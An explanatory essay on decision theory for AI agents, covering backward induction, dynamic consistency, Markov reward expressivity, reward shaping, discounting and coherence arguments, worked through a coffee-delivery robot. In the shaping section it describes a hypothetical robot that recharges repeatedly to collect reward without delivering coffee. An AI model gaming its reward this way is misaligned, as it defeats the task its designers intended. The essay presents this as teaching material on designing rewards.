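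Whether utilities are over end states or trajectories affects which points a planner can merge. The owner in the earlier example gave a run utility 0.7 if the robot spilled coffee on the tiles and wiped it up. Two robots may stand side by side with full cups and the same prospects of delivery, yet differ in expected utility because one of them mopped up a spill earlier. A planner can account for this by adding the note "has already spilled" to the description of the situation. Utilities over end states need no such note if the present situation is enough to predict the end state. With an arbitrary utility function over trajectories, the note may have to contain the whole history, in which case no two points merge and the planner has to use the full tree.

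### Stopping short of the endings

For most problems, no planner can search all the way to the endings. In principle, every chess position has an exact value: 1 if White can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. Backward induction would find this value by taking the maximum at White's moves and the minimum at Black's. In practice, Hammond (2026) explains in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that exact values are available only for positions with a short forced result or with at most seven pieces on the board. In other positions, a player looks a few moves ahead and then has to judge how good the resulting position is.

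Hammond treats such judgements as a general substitute for utilities. The agent cuts the tree off where its analysis has to stop, attaches a subjective evaluation to each cut, and folds back from there. Each evaluation is what the agent currently expects the missing part of the tree to turn out to be worth. In chess, one way to get it is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from a position with partly random moves and averages their results.

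A poor evaluation can change the first step even when the utilities are right. If the coffee robot looked only as far as the junction and guessed that the junction was worth 0.80, it would take the lift. Hammond recalls a case from 2006, when the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line many times.

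An agent can redo the analysis after every move. It discards the branches that are no longer possible, uses the saved effort to extend the remaining ones, and chooses again. But some omissions matter before the first move. A village that deepens its well may lower the water table under its neighbours, which a cost-benefit study limited to the village would miss. The village might do better to pay for a groundwater survey before it drills. Hammond's scheme can include such a survey as another option in the tree, but someone has to think of adding it.

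### What backward induction takes for granted

When the robot finds the corridor crowded, it compares 0.53 with 0.80. It ignores the lift it passed up and what it would have done in a clear corridor. Hammond has defended this way of choosing since the 1980s under the name consequentialism (a principle about decision trees, not the moral theory). He requires that an agent's choice of lottery, in any finite tree or in what later remains of it, depend only on which lotteries are still available, so the tree's shape and the branches already left behind make no difference.

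*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of a person who can take scones, or turn them down and then choose between cake and ice cream. If she plans to turn down the scones and have ice cream, she should also choose ice cream when her only options are cake and ice cream. Otherwise the scones, which she can no longer have, are affecting her choice.

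Under consequentialism, an agent can still care about the past, because the descriptions of the endings can include it, as they included regret in Allais's puzzle. But once each ending has its utility, branches that did not occur have no further influence on the agent's choice.

An agent that maximises expected utility has a fixed ranking of subtrees, where a subtree is the part of a decision tree that follows from some point. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines the value of a subtree as the highest expected utility of any lottery available in it. The agent always moves to the available subtree with the highest value, and neither the other options nor its earlier choices change how it ranks any two subtrees.

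Tarsney's second assumption is that the agent will keep maximising the same utility function. Suppose the coffee robot knows that a software update at the junction will replace its utility function with the two-valued one. After the update, it would go fast even through a crowd, so by its present utilities the junction is worth only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.74. The lift, at 0.85, is now the better first step.

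Ulysses had the same problem with the Sirens. He most wanted to hear them sing and then sail home, but he expected their song to make him want to stay on their island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a naive Ulysses, who sails unrestrained because he assumes he can follow any path through the tree, from a sophisticated one, who predicts his later choice and has himself tied to the mast. A sophisticated agent still uses backward induction, but it gives each later choice point the value of the branch it expects to take, judged by its present utilities. That value may be lower than the maximum.

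### When the later choice departs from the plan

Ulysses's preferences change on the way, but an agent can also abandon its plan while following the same rule throughout, if that rule violates independence. The rule that minimises effort subject to a reliability target is an example. With a target of 0.90, the robot chose plan A, which takes 2 units of effort, over plan B, which takes none, but it chose B when a fair coin toss could result in a colleague making the delivery instead. Suppose the colleague delivers the coffee if the coin lands heads, and the robot can wait for the result before acting.

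Before the toss, the robot's policy is therefore "B if tails". Then the coin lands tails. B now succeeds with probability 0.89, which misses the target, so the robot chooses A, even though it has learned nothing new about A or B and expected to face this choice half the time.

An expected utility maximiser cannot get into this position. If the colleague's delivery has utility 1, each policy is worth 0.5 × 1 plus 0.5 times the expected utility of A or B, so whichever plan is better after the toss is also better before it. But any violation of independence can cause this kind of problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B on their own, but prefers B to A when each is mixed with C. We can then build a decision tree in which a chance event first determines whether the agent gets C or a choice between A and B. Before the event, the agent will plan to choose B, but if it gets the choice, it will pick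 A.

The property that fails here is dynamic consistency, which the philosopher Edward McClennen described as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice", as quoted in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012). *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) gives a fuller version, in which a plan that is optimal at one point is also optimal at every earlier point and at every later point that the agent has a positive chance of reaching.

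The coffee robot could respond in the sophisticated way. It would foresee that it will choose A after tails and accept an average of 1 unit of effort, although its own rule ranks "B if tails" higher. It would even spend half a unit in advance on a device that disables plan A, since that leaves a success probability of 0.945 and halves the average effort. Yet it could have followed the same policy without the device and saved that half unit. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that sophisticated agents are safe from exploitation. Elliott Thornley raised this kind of objection, and the post's author conceded the point in a note.

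McClennen's own answer was resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best policy at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it considered only what lies ahead. A resolute robot uses B after tails. *On The Independence Axiom* favours this option and compares it to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this approach. If the agent values keeping its commitments, its outcomes should already reflect this, and if it does not, it is hard to see what choosing against its preferences would mean. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have a different sort of tree in mind, in which the agent has no real choice at the later "choice points".

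Resolute choice also takes more computation. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), it can use dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, only as an auxiliary tool at best. The agent can no longer decide what to do after tails without considering what happens after heads, so in general it has to compare whole policies, and there may be billions of them.

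Hammond draws the opposite lesson, that preferences should satisfy independence. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, asks when an agent's preferences between pairs of options can guide it through every finite decision tree without mistakes that it could have seen coming. Bad luck does not count as a mistake. Leonard Savage's car buyer, whom Hammond quotes, does make one. The buyer orders a $2,134.56 car with a radio, for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling, although he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences can guide an agent in this way only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. (Continuity is a separate assumption.)

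The proof relies on Hammond's view that an agent's behaviour at a point is whatever it chooses when it treats that point as the start of a new tree. On this view, earlier intentions don't count, so plan and choice cannot conflict, and Hammond says that dynamic consistency holds by construction. A resolute agent rejects this view, and the theorem gives the agent no further reason to accept it.

Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, derive independence from premises that are easier to inspect. In their example, an ice-cream seller's profit depends on whether the day is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the tree with the weather first, with the crowd first, or with a single chance point that has four branches. Sarin and Wakker assume that all three trees should lead to the same preferences, and that the seller can fold back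 each one by any evaluation method that meets a few mild conditions. Folding back lets her evaluate the warm-day profits without looking at the cold-day profits when the weather comes first, and the big-crowd profits without the small-crowd ones when the crowd comes first. A theorem by W. M. Gorman then implies that she can do this for every combination of the four cases, which is Savage's form of independence.

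The argument needs both drawings, because many rules that violate independence can be folded back in one fixed order. Using both orders is hard to object to when the order is only the analyst's choice of how to draw the problem. So someone who wants to keep preferences that violate independence will usually have to give up folding back, as Sarin and Wakker say McClennen and the economist Mark Machina do.

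### Choosing from a blurred picture

So far the robot has seen the corridor perfectly. Now suppose its camera is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the corridor is clear or crowded. The robot cannot look up the value of "clear" or "crowded", because it does not know which is true. It can instead use its belief state, the probability it gives to each possible state after everything it has seen and done.

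If b is the probability that the corridor is clear, the fast route is worth 0.95b + 0.53(1 − b) = 0.53 + 0.42b, and the value at the junction is

V(b) = max(0.80, 0.53 + 0.42b)

The fast route is better when b is above 0.27 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.64. A "clear" reading raises b from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the fast route worth 0.866. A "crowded" reading lowers b to 0.2, which makes the slow route better, at 0.80. The two readings are equally likely, so the junction is now worth 0.833. The lift is worth 0.85, so the robot takes the lift. The junction is the better first step only if the camera is right at least about 88 per cent of the time. A camera that is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the robot would take the slow route whatever the camera showed.

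With more steps, the recurrence runs over belief states instead of states. After each action and observation, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and two histories that lead to the same belief state can share a value. The drawback is that there are many more belief states than states. A corridor has two states, but b can be any number from 0 to 1, and a belief about a building with many corridors needs a probability for every combination of clear and crowded ones.

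The same calculation determines whether an agent should get information before acting. Huntley and Troffaes describe a walker in the Lake District who can take a waterproof or leave it at home. With the waterproof, her utility is 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, her utility is 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. She can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast, which lowers her utility by 1. They use no probabilities, so suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely and that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. Without the newspaper, both options have an expected utility of 12.5. With it, she takes the waterproof only if the forecast is rain, and her expected utility is 13 after subtracting 1 for the newspaper. Buying the newspaper is therefore her best first step, even though its only direct effect is to lower her utility. If the forecast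 were right 70 per cent of the time, buying the newspaper and going without it would have the same expected utility.

### Which other rules allow a recurrence?

Backward induction can work without expected utility. An agent that ranks policies by their worst possible outcome can use it by taking the minimum at each chance point, because the worst of several worst cases is the worst case overall. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* characterises a class of rules that allow backward induction when the agent has no information about the probabilities. Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction can work even for rules that leave some options unranked.

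*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a more general answer, with three conditions that together yield a recurrence. The recurrence is named after Richard Bellman, whose 1957 book stated the principle that the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the situation reached. The first condition is that the agent has a summary of its history that it can update at each step and that is enough to predict the next one. This summary may be the current state or a belief state. The second is that the score of a trajectory can be built up from contributions at each step, again using some summary of the history. A utility over finite trajectories can always meet this second condition if the summary is the whole history and only the last step contributes, but then the recurrence saves no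 computation.

The third condition, on uncertainty, is that combining the possible scores in two stages must give the same result as combining them all at once, and a contribution that is already certain must not affect how the uncertain ones are combined. Ordinary averages meet both requirements, as does a risk-sensitive measure that averages the exponentials of the scores and then takes a logarithm. This measure can penalise or favour variable results. To go from evaluating one policy to finding the best one, Rosas and colleagues also require that improving a later value never lowers an earlier one.

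Conditional value at risk, a cautious measure that averages only the worst results, generally fails the two-stage test. In one example, the measure averages the worst half of the results, and a fair coin leads to one of two branches. The first branch gives an even chance of clean delivery (utility 1) or no delivery (0), and the second gives an even chance of clean delivery (1) or a spill (0.4). Applied to all four equally likely results at once, the measure gives 0.2, the average of 0 and 0.4. Applied in two stages, it gives 0 for the first branch and 0.4 for the second, and the worst half of those is 0. A planner that folded back with this measure would be more pessimistic than one that applied it to the whole policy, and the two might choose different first steps.

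When a condition fails, Rosas and colleagues recommend enlarging the state or transforming the scores or probabilities. Conditional value at risk becomes an ordinary average if the planner reweights the probabilities towards the worst trajectories, but it must first identify those trajectories.

Enlarging the state would also help the robot with the reliability target. Before the toss, it can calculate that success is certain after heads, so a success probability of 0.80 after tails is enough for 0.90 overall. If it stores the 0.80 requirement as part of the state, plan B meets it after tails, with a success probability of 0.89, and the robot does what it planned. Its choice after tails then depends on what would have happened after heads.

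## When can step-by-step rewards replace a utility over outcomes?

Backward induction needs numbers only for final outcomes, but in reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers it receives at each step. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest step.

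The rewards of a whole run add up to its return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Below 1, it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. People often confuse reward with value, but a reward belongs to a single step, whereas a value takes in everything that may follow. The junction on the coffee robot's route pays no reward at all, yet it was worth 0.875 because good deliveries were likely from there. In this notation, backward induction becomes

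V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

A utility over endings is the special case of step-by-step rewards in which the discount factor γ is 1 and every reward is zero except the last, which equals the utility of the ending. Each run's return then equals the utility of its ending, so the two methods rank all policies the same way.

This works only if γ is exactly 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, every run on a given route takes the same number of steps, and the slow route takes eight steps more than the fast one. Measured from when the fast route finishes, the slow route is worth 0.80 × 0.99⁸, or about 0.738. The fast route is worth 0.74, so it now ranks higher, because discounting makes the ranking depend on when a run ends as well as how it ends.

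### Paying the change in utility

Any utility function on trajectories can become a reward function if the rewards may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues give the recipe. Assign a utility to every unfinished history as well as to the finished ones, and pay for each step the change that it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history before the latest step t, and h·t is the history with t added. The rewards over a run add up to the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the empty history, because the other terms cancel. The utility of the empty history is the same for every run.

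Step-by-step rewards can reproduce a utility over outcomes, but they may need to depend on earlier steps. Suppose the owner who dislikes wet tiles assigns utility 1 to a delivery with no spills, 0.7 to a delivery where the robot spilled and wiped up any number of times, and 0 to a run where no coffee arrives. If every unfinished run has utility 0, the last step must give 1 or 0.7 for the same full cup, depending on whether the robot spilled earlier. Subtracting 0.3 at the first spill and giving 1 for every delivery doesn't remove this dependence. A robot that spilled and then failed to deliver would end with −0.3 instead of the owner's utility of 0, so the last step of a failed run would have to add 0.3 if the robot had spilled and nothing otherwise. In general, the reward for a step depends on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources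 may be unable to compute it.

### The reward hypothesis and a fifth axiom

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of a goal for this to work with Markov rewards. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories and let the discount γ(t) vary with the step t. They found that the preference must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

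The new axiom compares the sizes of preferences, which we can do without mentioning utilities. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. The axiom uses a mixture of this sort to require that putting step t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), whatever A and B are. In terms of utilities:

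u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Suppose someone has an even chance of a wonderful evening or a dull one, and must wash up first in one of the two cases. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires her not to mind which evening the washing-up delays.

The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history at 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. If B is the empty history, the equation becomes

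u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

which is a discounted sum of rewards, written one step at a time. In the other direction, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom.

The owner with the wet tiles satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. Let t be a spill that the robot wipes up. A delivery is better than no delivery by 1, but by only 0.7 after a spill, so γ(t) would have to be 0.7. But a clean delivery is better than a delivery with one spill by 0.3, and putting a further spill before each makes them equally good, so γ(t) would also have to be 0. If she instead took off another 30 per cent for every spill, so that two spills gave 0.49, a γ(t) of 0.7 would fit every comparison. The reward would then need no record of earlier spills, because each spill would scale down whatever came after it. But she cares whether the tiles got wet at all, and a Markov reward can't depend on that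 unless the state records it. Adding the note "has already spilled", which let a planner merge histories, to the state solves this problem, because the reward for the last step can then be 1 or 0.7 according to the note.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already ranked similar conditions on preferences by strictness. Their memorylessness axiom requires that adding the same beginning to two lotteries never changes which is better. It leads to the equation above, with a multiplier that may exceed 1. A stricter axiom, additivity, leads to an undiscounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference covers both cases if γ(t) may exceed 1.

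Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strictest condition is that only the start and end states matter. Utility then takes the form Φ(end) − Φ(start), where the potential Φ gives each state a number. The matching reward for a step from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which requires no memory of earlier steps. So a Markov reward can always express a utility over end states, as long as the states include everything the utility depends on. A utility over trajectories may not have a Markov reward that expresses it.

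### The zero point starts to matter

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change an agent's choices if runs differ in length, whereas adding one to a utility function cannot. If we add 0.01 to each step's reward, the robot can collect as much reward by waiting for 100 steps as by delivering the coffee. So in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the reward function is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, but not up to adding a constant.

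*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but each choice of 2 has a one-half chance of ending the run before the agent receives the reward. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing 1 is worth 1, and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes them to −2 and −1. The cautious policy is then worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3. The dangerous policy is now better because it soon stops the losses, since a sum of rewards implicitly gives zero to everything after the end.

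Wyeth and Hutter work with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises a sum of rewards. They replace the sum with a utility on whole histories, so they must decide what utility to give a history that breaks off. One can treat the break as the agent's death and give the unfinished history its own utility, or treat it as a gap in the agent's predictions, where the agent doesn't know what comes next. They find no strong argument that such breaks in AIXI's predictions usually correspond to death.

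### One trip by carpet, one by tiles

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who has a task in mind for an agent in a known environment and wants a Markov reward function that expresses it. This is easy if the task is to follow one particular policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest a reward of 1 for the action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other.

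But specifying one best policy doesn't rank the others. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The ranking of the other policies matters because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A ranking of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under twenty. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

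Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and we can restage it with the coffee robot. The robot delivers a cup every morning and every afternoon, and each time it takes either the carpet or the tiles. To spread the wear, the owner wants it to take the carpet on one of the two trips and the tiles on the other, and she does not mind which way round. Let CT stand for carpet in the morning and tiles in the afternoon, and so on. The value of a policy is what it earns in all the mornings plus what it earns in all the afternoons. Therefore

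V(CT) + V(TC) = V(CC) + V(TT)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If CT and TC are both optimal, with value v, the right-hand side is 2v. Neither CC nor TT can exceed v, so both must equal v, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. No reward could even put CT and TC above the other two without making them all optimal, since the left-hand side would then be larger than the right. Changing the discount does not help. The same difficulty affects an agent on a grid that must always move in one direction, whichever direction it picks.

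In the other counterexample, the designer wants a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the robot never visits the basement, but the owner wants a policy that would turn left there. A policy that would turn right there earns the same rewards.

Bowling and colleagues trace these failures to different causes. The basement policies lead to identical histories, so on their account the owner's insistence does not count as a goal. The carpet preference is about histories, but it breaks the fifth axiom, which allows a step to shrink a preference by the factor γ(t) but not to reverse it. The owner prefers the tiles in the afternoon if the robot spent the morning on the carpet, and the carpet if it spent the morning on the tiles. The remedy is again to add a little memory to the state. If the state records which route the robot took last, a Markov reward can favour alternating.

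Abel and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which acceptable policies need only beat all the unacceptable ones. Suppose only TT is unacceptable. No reward can make the other three policies equally good and TT worse, because the equation would then make TT equal to them. But a reward of 1 for each trip by carpet and 0 for each trip by tiles meets the lenient standard, since every policy except TT then earns something.

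### Finding a reward, or showing there is none

For a given environment and task, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the unknown reward for that action in that state. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming is a standard way to solve many of these at once.

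If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it in one state at a time, and a path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one has to cross the fringe. The program looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than the fringe policies by the widest possible margin. If the margin is positive, it returns the rewards. Otherwise, no reward function meets these conditions.

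The running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the task and environment, but a task that ranks every policy can be very large. With three actions in each of ten states, there are 59,049 deterministic policies to rank. The method also requires that rewards can take any value. If every reward must be 0 or 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will work in.

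To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets had one under the lenient standard, and fewer did when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets of policies are also a poor sample of what people want.

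In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely careful. Under both, an agent beside the fire moved in a safe direction until a slip carried it forward. With the reward that the linear program had found, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This difference is to be expected, since the linear program was given the acceptable policies.

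### Several objectives, and aversion to risk

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each step several rewards instead of one and counts a policy as acceptable if its return on every reward reaches a set minimum. He solves the carpet problem with two rewards and a discount of 0.9. Each trip by carpet gets 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and each trip by tiles gets 0 on both. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of carpet trips has to be between 2 and 8. CT (5.26) and TC (4.74) pass, while CC (10) and TT (0) fail. Miura proves that suitable rewards and minimums exist for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, except where an unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one.

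The robot can pass this test and still cause uneven wear. If it tosses a coin once and then follows either CC or TT forever, its expected number of carpet trips is 5, so it passes, but the owner gets uneven wear whichever way the coin lands. Under the independence axiom, an even chance of two unacceptable outcomes should also be unacceptable, and Miura remarks that tasks of this sort can violate that axiom.

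Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can stand in for several only when the rule for combining the objectives amounts to a weighted sum, like the one Haddawy and Hanks used for separate goals. This excludes maximising whichever objective is doing worst, except in degenerate cases. It also excludes maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another, and putting one objective strictly first and using the rest to break ties. Under the worst-objective rule, for example, if the agent can earn a point on either of two objectives, its best choice depends on which has fewer points so far, and a Markov reward cannot depend on those totals.

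*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps the strict priorities and gives up the continuity axiom instead. It proves that completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness together lead to a list of rewards in order of priority, where a later reward matters only if all the earlier ones tie. An owner who would accept no extra risk of injury for any amount of coffee could put injuries first on the list.

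Aversion to risk causes a different problem. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the last. The resulting utility over trajectories satisfies the four axioms, but Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards cannot express it, because they can only change the total's scale and zero point.

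That result assumes one fixed discount. The varying discount of Bowling and colleagues lets in at least one exception. Let G be a plain sum of rewards, none of them negative, and let the agent's utility be U(G) = 1 − e^(−αG), a standard formula for aversion to risk in which α is positive. If the next step pays r and the rest of the run pays G, then

U(r + G) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) · U(G)

This has the form of their theorem, with 1 − e^(−αr) as the new reward and e^(−αr) as the discount. Each gain reduces the weight on later rewards, and the agent doesn't need to remember its total. Other concave functions generally require the state to include the running total.

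Skalse and Abate also consider tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". Two runs may consist of the same steps even though the agent could have returned to the start in only one of them. They argue that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks either.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make these results part of a more general study of goals. They treat reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. They also warn against combining goals by combining behaviour. For example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one on some days, and the big cheese and a small pink one on others. If it wants all three and averages its two usual routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.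 It has to combine the goals first and then plan a route.

Two further papers vary the axioms. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms, including dynamic consistency, for preferences that may depend on the past. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment. The axiom then doesn't cover the agent's own random choices, which allows the bonuses that some training methods give for varied behaviour.

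### Paying for progress

So far, rewards have only defined the task. As Abel and colleagues point out, they can also serve as breadcrumbs that help an agent learn it. A robot that gets a reward only on delivery may wander about for a long time before it receives anything, so designers add rewards for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a potential Φ(s) and adds this amount when the agent moves from s to s′:

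F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels out of the sum because it is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero at every ending, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies start from s₀, so they all receive the same addition and their ranking does not change. If different endings have different potentials, the additions change the utilities of the endings and may change which policy is best.

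Suppose a designer gives the robot a reward of 0.1 every time it recharges, because a full battery helps with deliveries. The robot can then recharge, drive around until the battery is flat, and recharge again. It gets as much reward from ten rounds of this as from a delivery, without delivering any coffee. Suppose the designer instead rewards changes in a potential that is 0.1 for a full battery and 0 for a flat one, with no discounting. The robot then loses 0.1 when it runs the battery down, which cancels the 0.1 it gained by recharging.

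The designer's mistake was to reward recharging for its own sake, when it matters only because it helps the robot deliver. Suppose the robot delivers with probability 0.80 if it leaves at once and 0.95 if it recharges first. Recharging already adds 0.15 to the value of the robot's situation, so a robot that plans ahead needs no further reason to do it. If the designer also gives a reward of 0.15 for recharging, the benefit counts twice. On a day with a long queue at the charger, recharging first might lower the chance of delivery to 0.70. The robot would still recharge, because 0.70 + 0.15 is more than 0.80.

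Values can safely guide an agent if they are used as potentials. When Φ(s) is the true value of each state, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. At the start of the earlier decision tree, the expected shaped reward would be 0 for heading to the junction and 0.85 − 0.875 = −0.025 for taking the lift. A robot that looked only one step ahead would then choose as well as one that had folded back the whole tree. The designer would have to know the values already, so in practice Φ is a rough guess. A bad guess may slow the robot's learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

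### What a discount does to late harms

A constant discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite even if the agent runs for ever, provided the rewards are bounded. It also determines how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward's weight halves about every 69 steps and falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, after 500 steps. A benefit of 1 now therefore outweighs any single harm of less than about 152 that occurs 500 steps later.

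The agent would even accept a harm of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards, for ever, in return for one benefit of 1 today. The weights for all steps add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, but those from step 500 onwards add up to only about 0.66, which is less than today's weight of 1.

How soon this happens depends on the length of a step. For an agent that acts once a second, 500 steps take a little over eight minutes. For one that acts once a day, they take about sixteen months. If a programmer makes the robot act twice as often but leaves γ at 0.99, its horizon is halved in real time. To keep the same horizon, the programmer would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

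A discount factor of 0.99 is right if each step brings a 1 per cent chance that everything stops, because the expected undiscounted return then equals the discounted return without that risk. In that case the discount represents a belief about the world. An agent that uses the same discount when there is no such risk behaves as if there were one.

A constant discount at least keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time. Bowling and colleagues mention people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 arrives. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.99 per day values $110 a day later at $108.90, so it prefers to wait whether it chooses now or on day 100. But a consistent agent can still stick to a plan that causes great harm later.

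Late effects matter more for agents that never restart. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe agents that keep learning through one uninterrupted lifetime, where the consequences of their actions persist. They want such agents to work out how delays, risks and competing objectives should affect a choice, and to revise this as priorities change. This is one of ten properties they list, and they know of no published evaluation of an agent that combines all ten.

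An owner might want her coffee soon and still want a serious harm to count in full, whenever it happens. These preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. Adding one idle step at the start shrinks the difference in utility between coffee and no coffee by 1 per cent but leaves the difference between harm and no harm unchanged, so no single γ(t) fits both. Step-by-step rewards can still represent her preferences if the discount is set to 1 and a clock is added to the state, so that the reward for coffee falls over time and the penalty for harm does not.

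## Must a competent agent have a single utility function?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms specify which preferences fit a utility function, but not why a capable agent should have such preferences. Coherence arguments are meant to give a reason. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, defines a coherence theorem as a result showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". The usual penalty is that the agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. If capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and only expected utility maximisers reliably avoid them, then capable agents will behave like expected utility maximisers. Many predictions about advanced AI start from that conclusion.

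### Three pizzas and a penny

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utilities fit these preferences, because the utility of onion pizza would have to be higher than itself.

The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. Before it arrives, she accepts an offer to switch to onion for free, and then another to switch from onion to mushroom, also for free. She is back to mushroom and has one penny less. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, has a version with fruit in which the agent pays a little at every swap.

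The diner loses out only if she cares which pizza she ends up with and would rather keep her penny. For anyone who doesn't care about pennies, Yudkowsky suggests counting the wasted time. At least one of the diner's preferences must be strong enough that she would pay to satisfy it, and she must decide on each offer without considering later ones. If she knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she pays her penny for the pineapple, refuses the onion and is no worse off.

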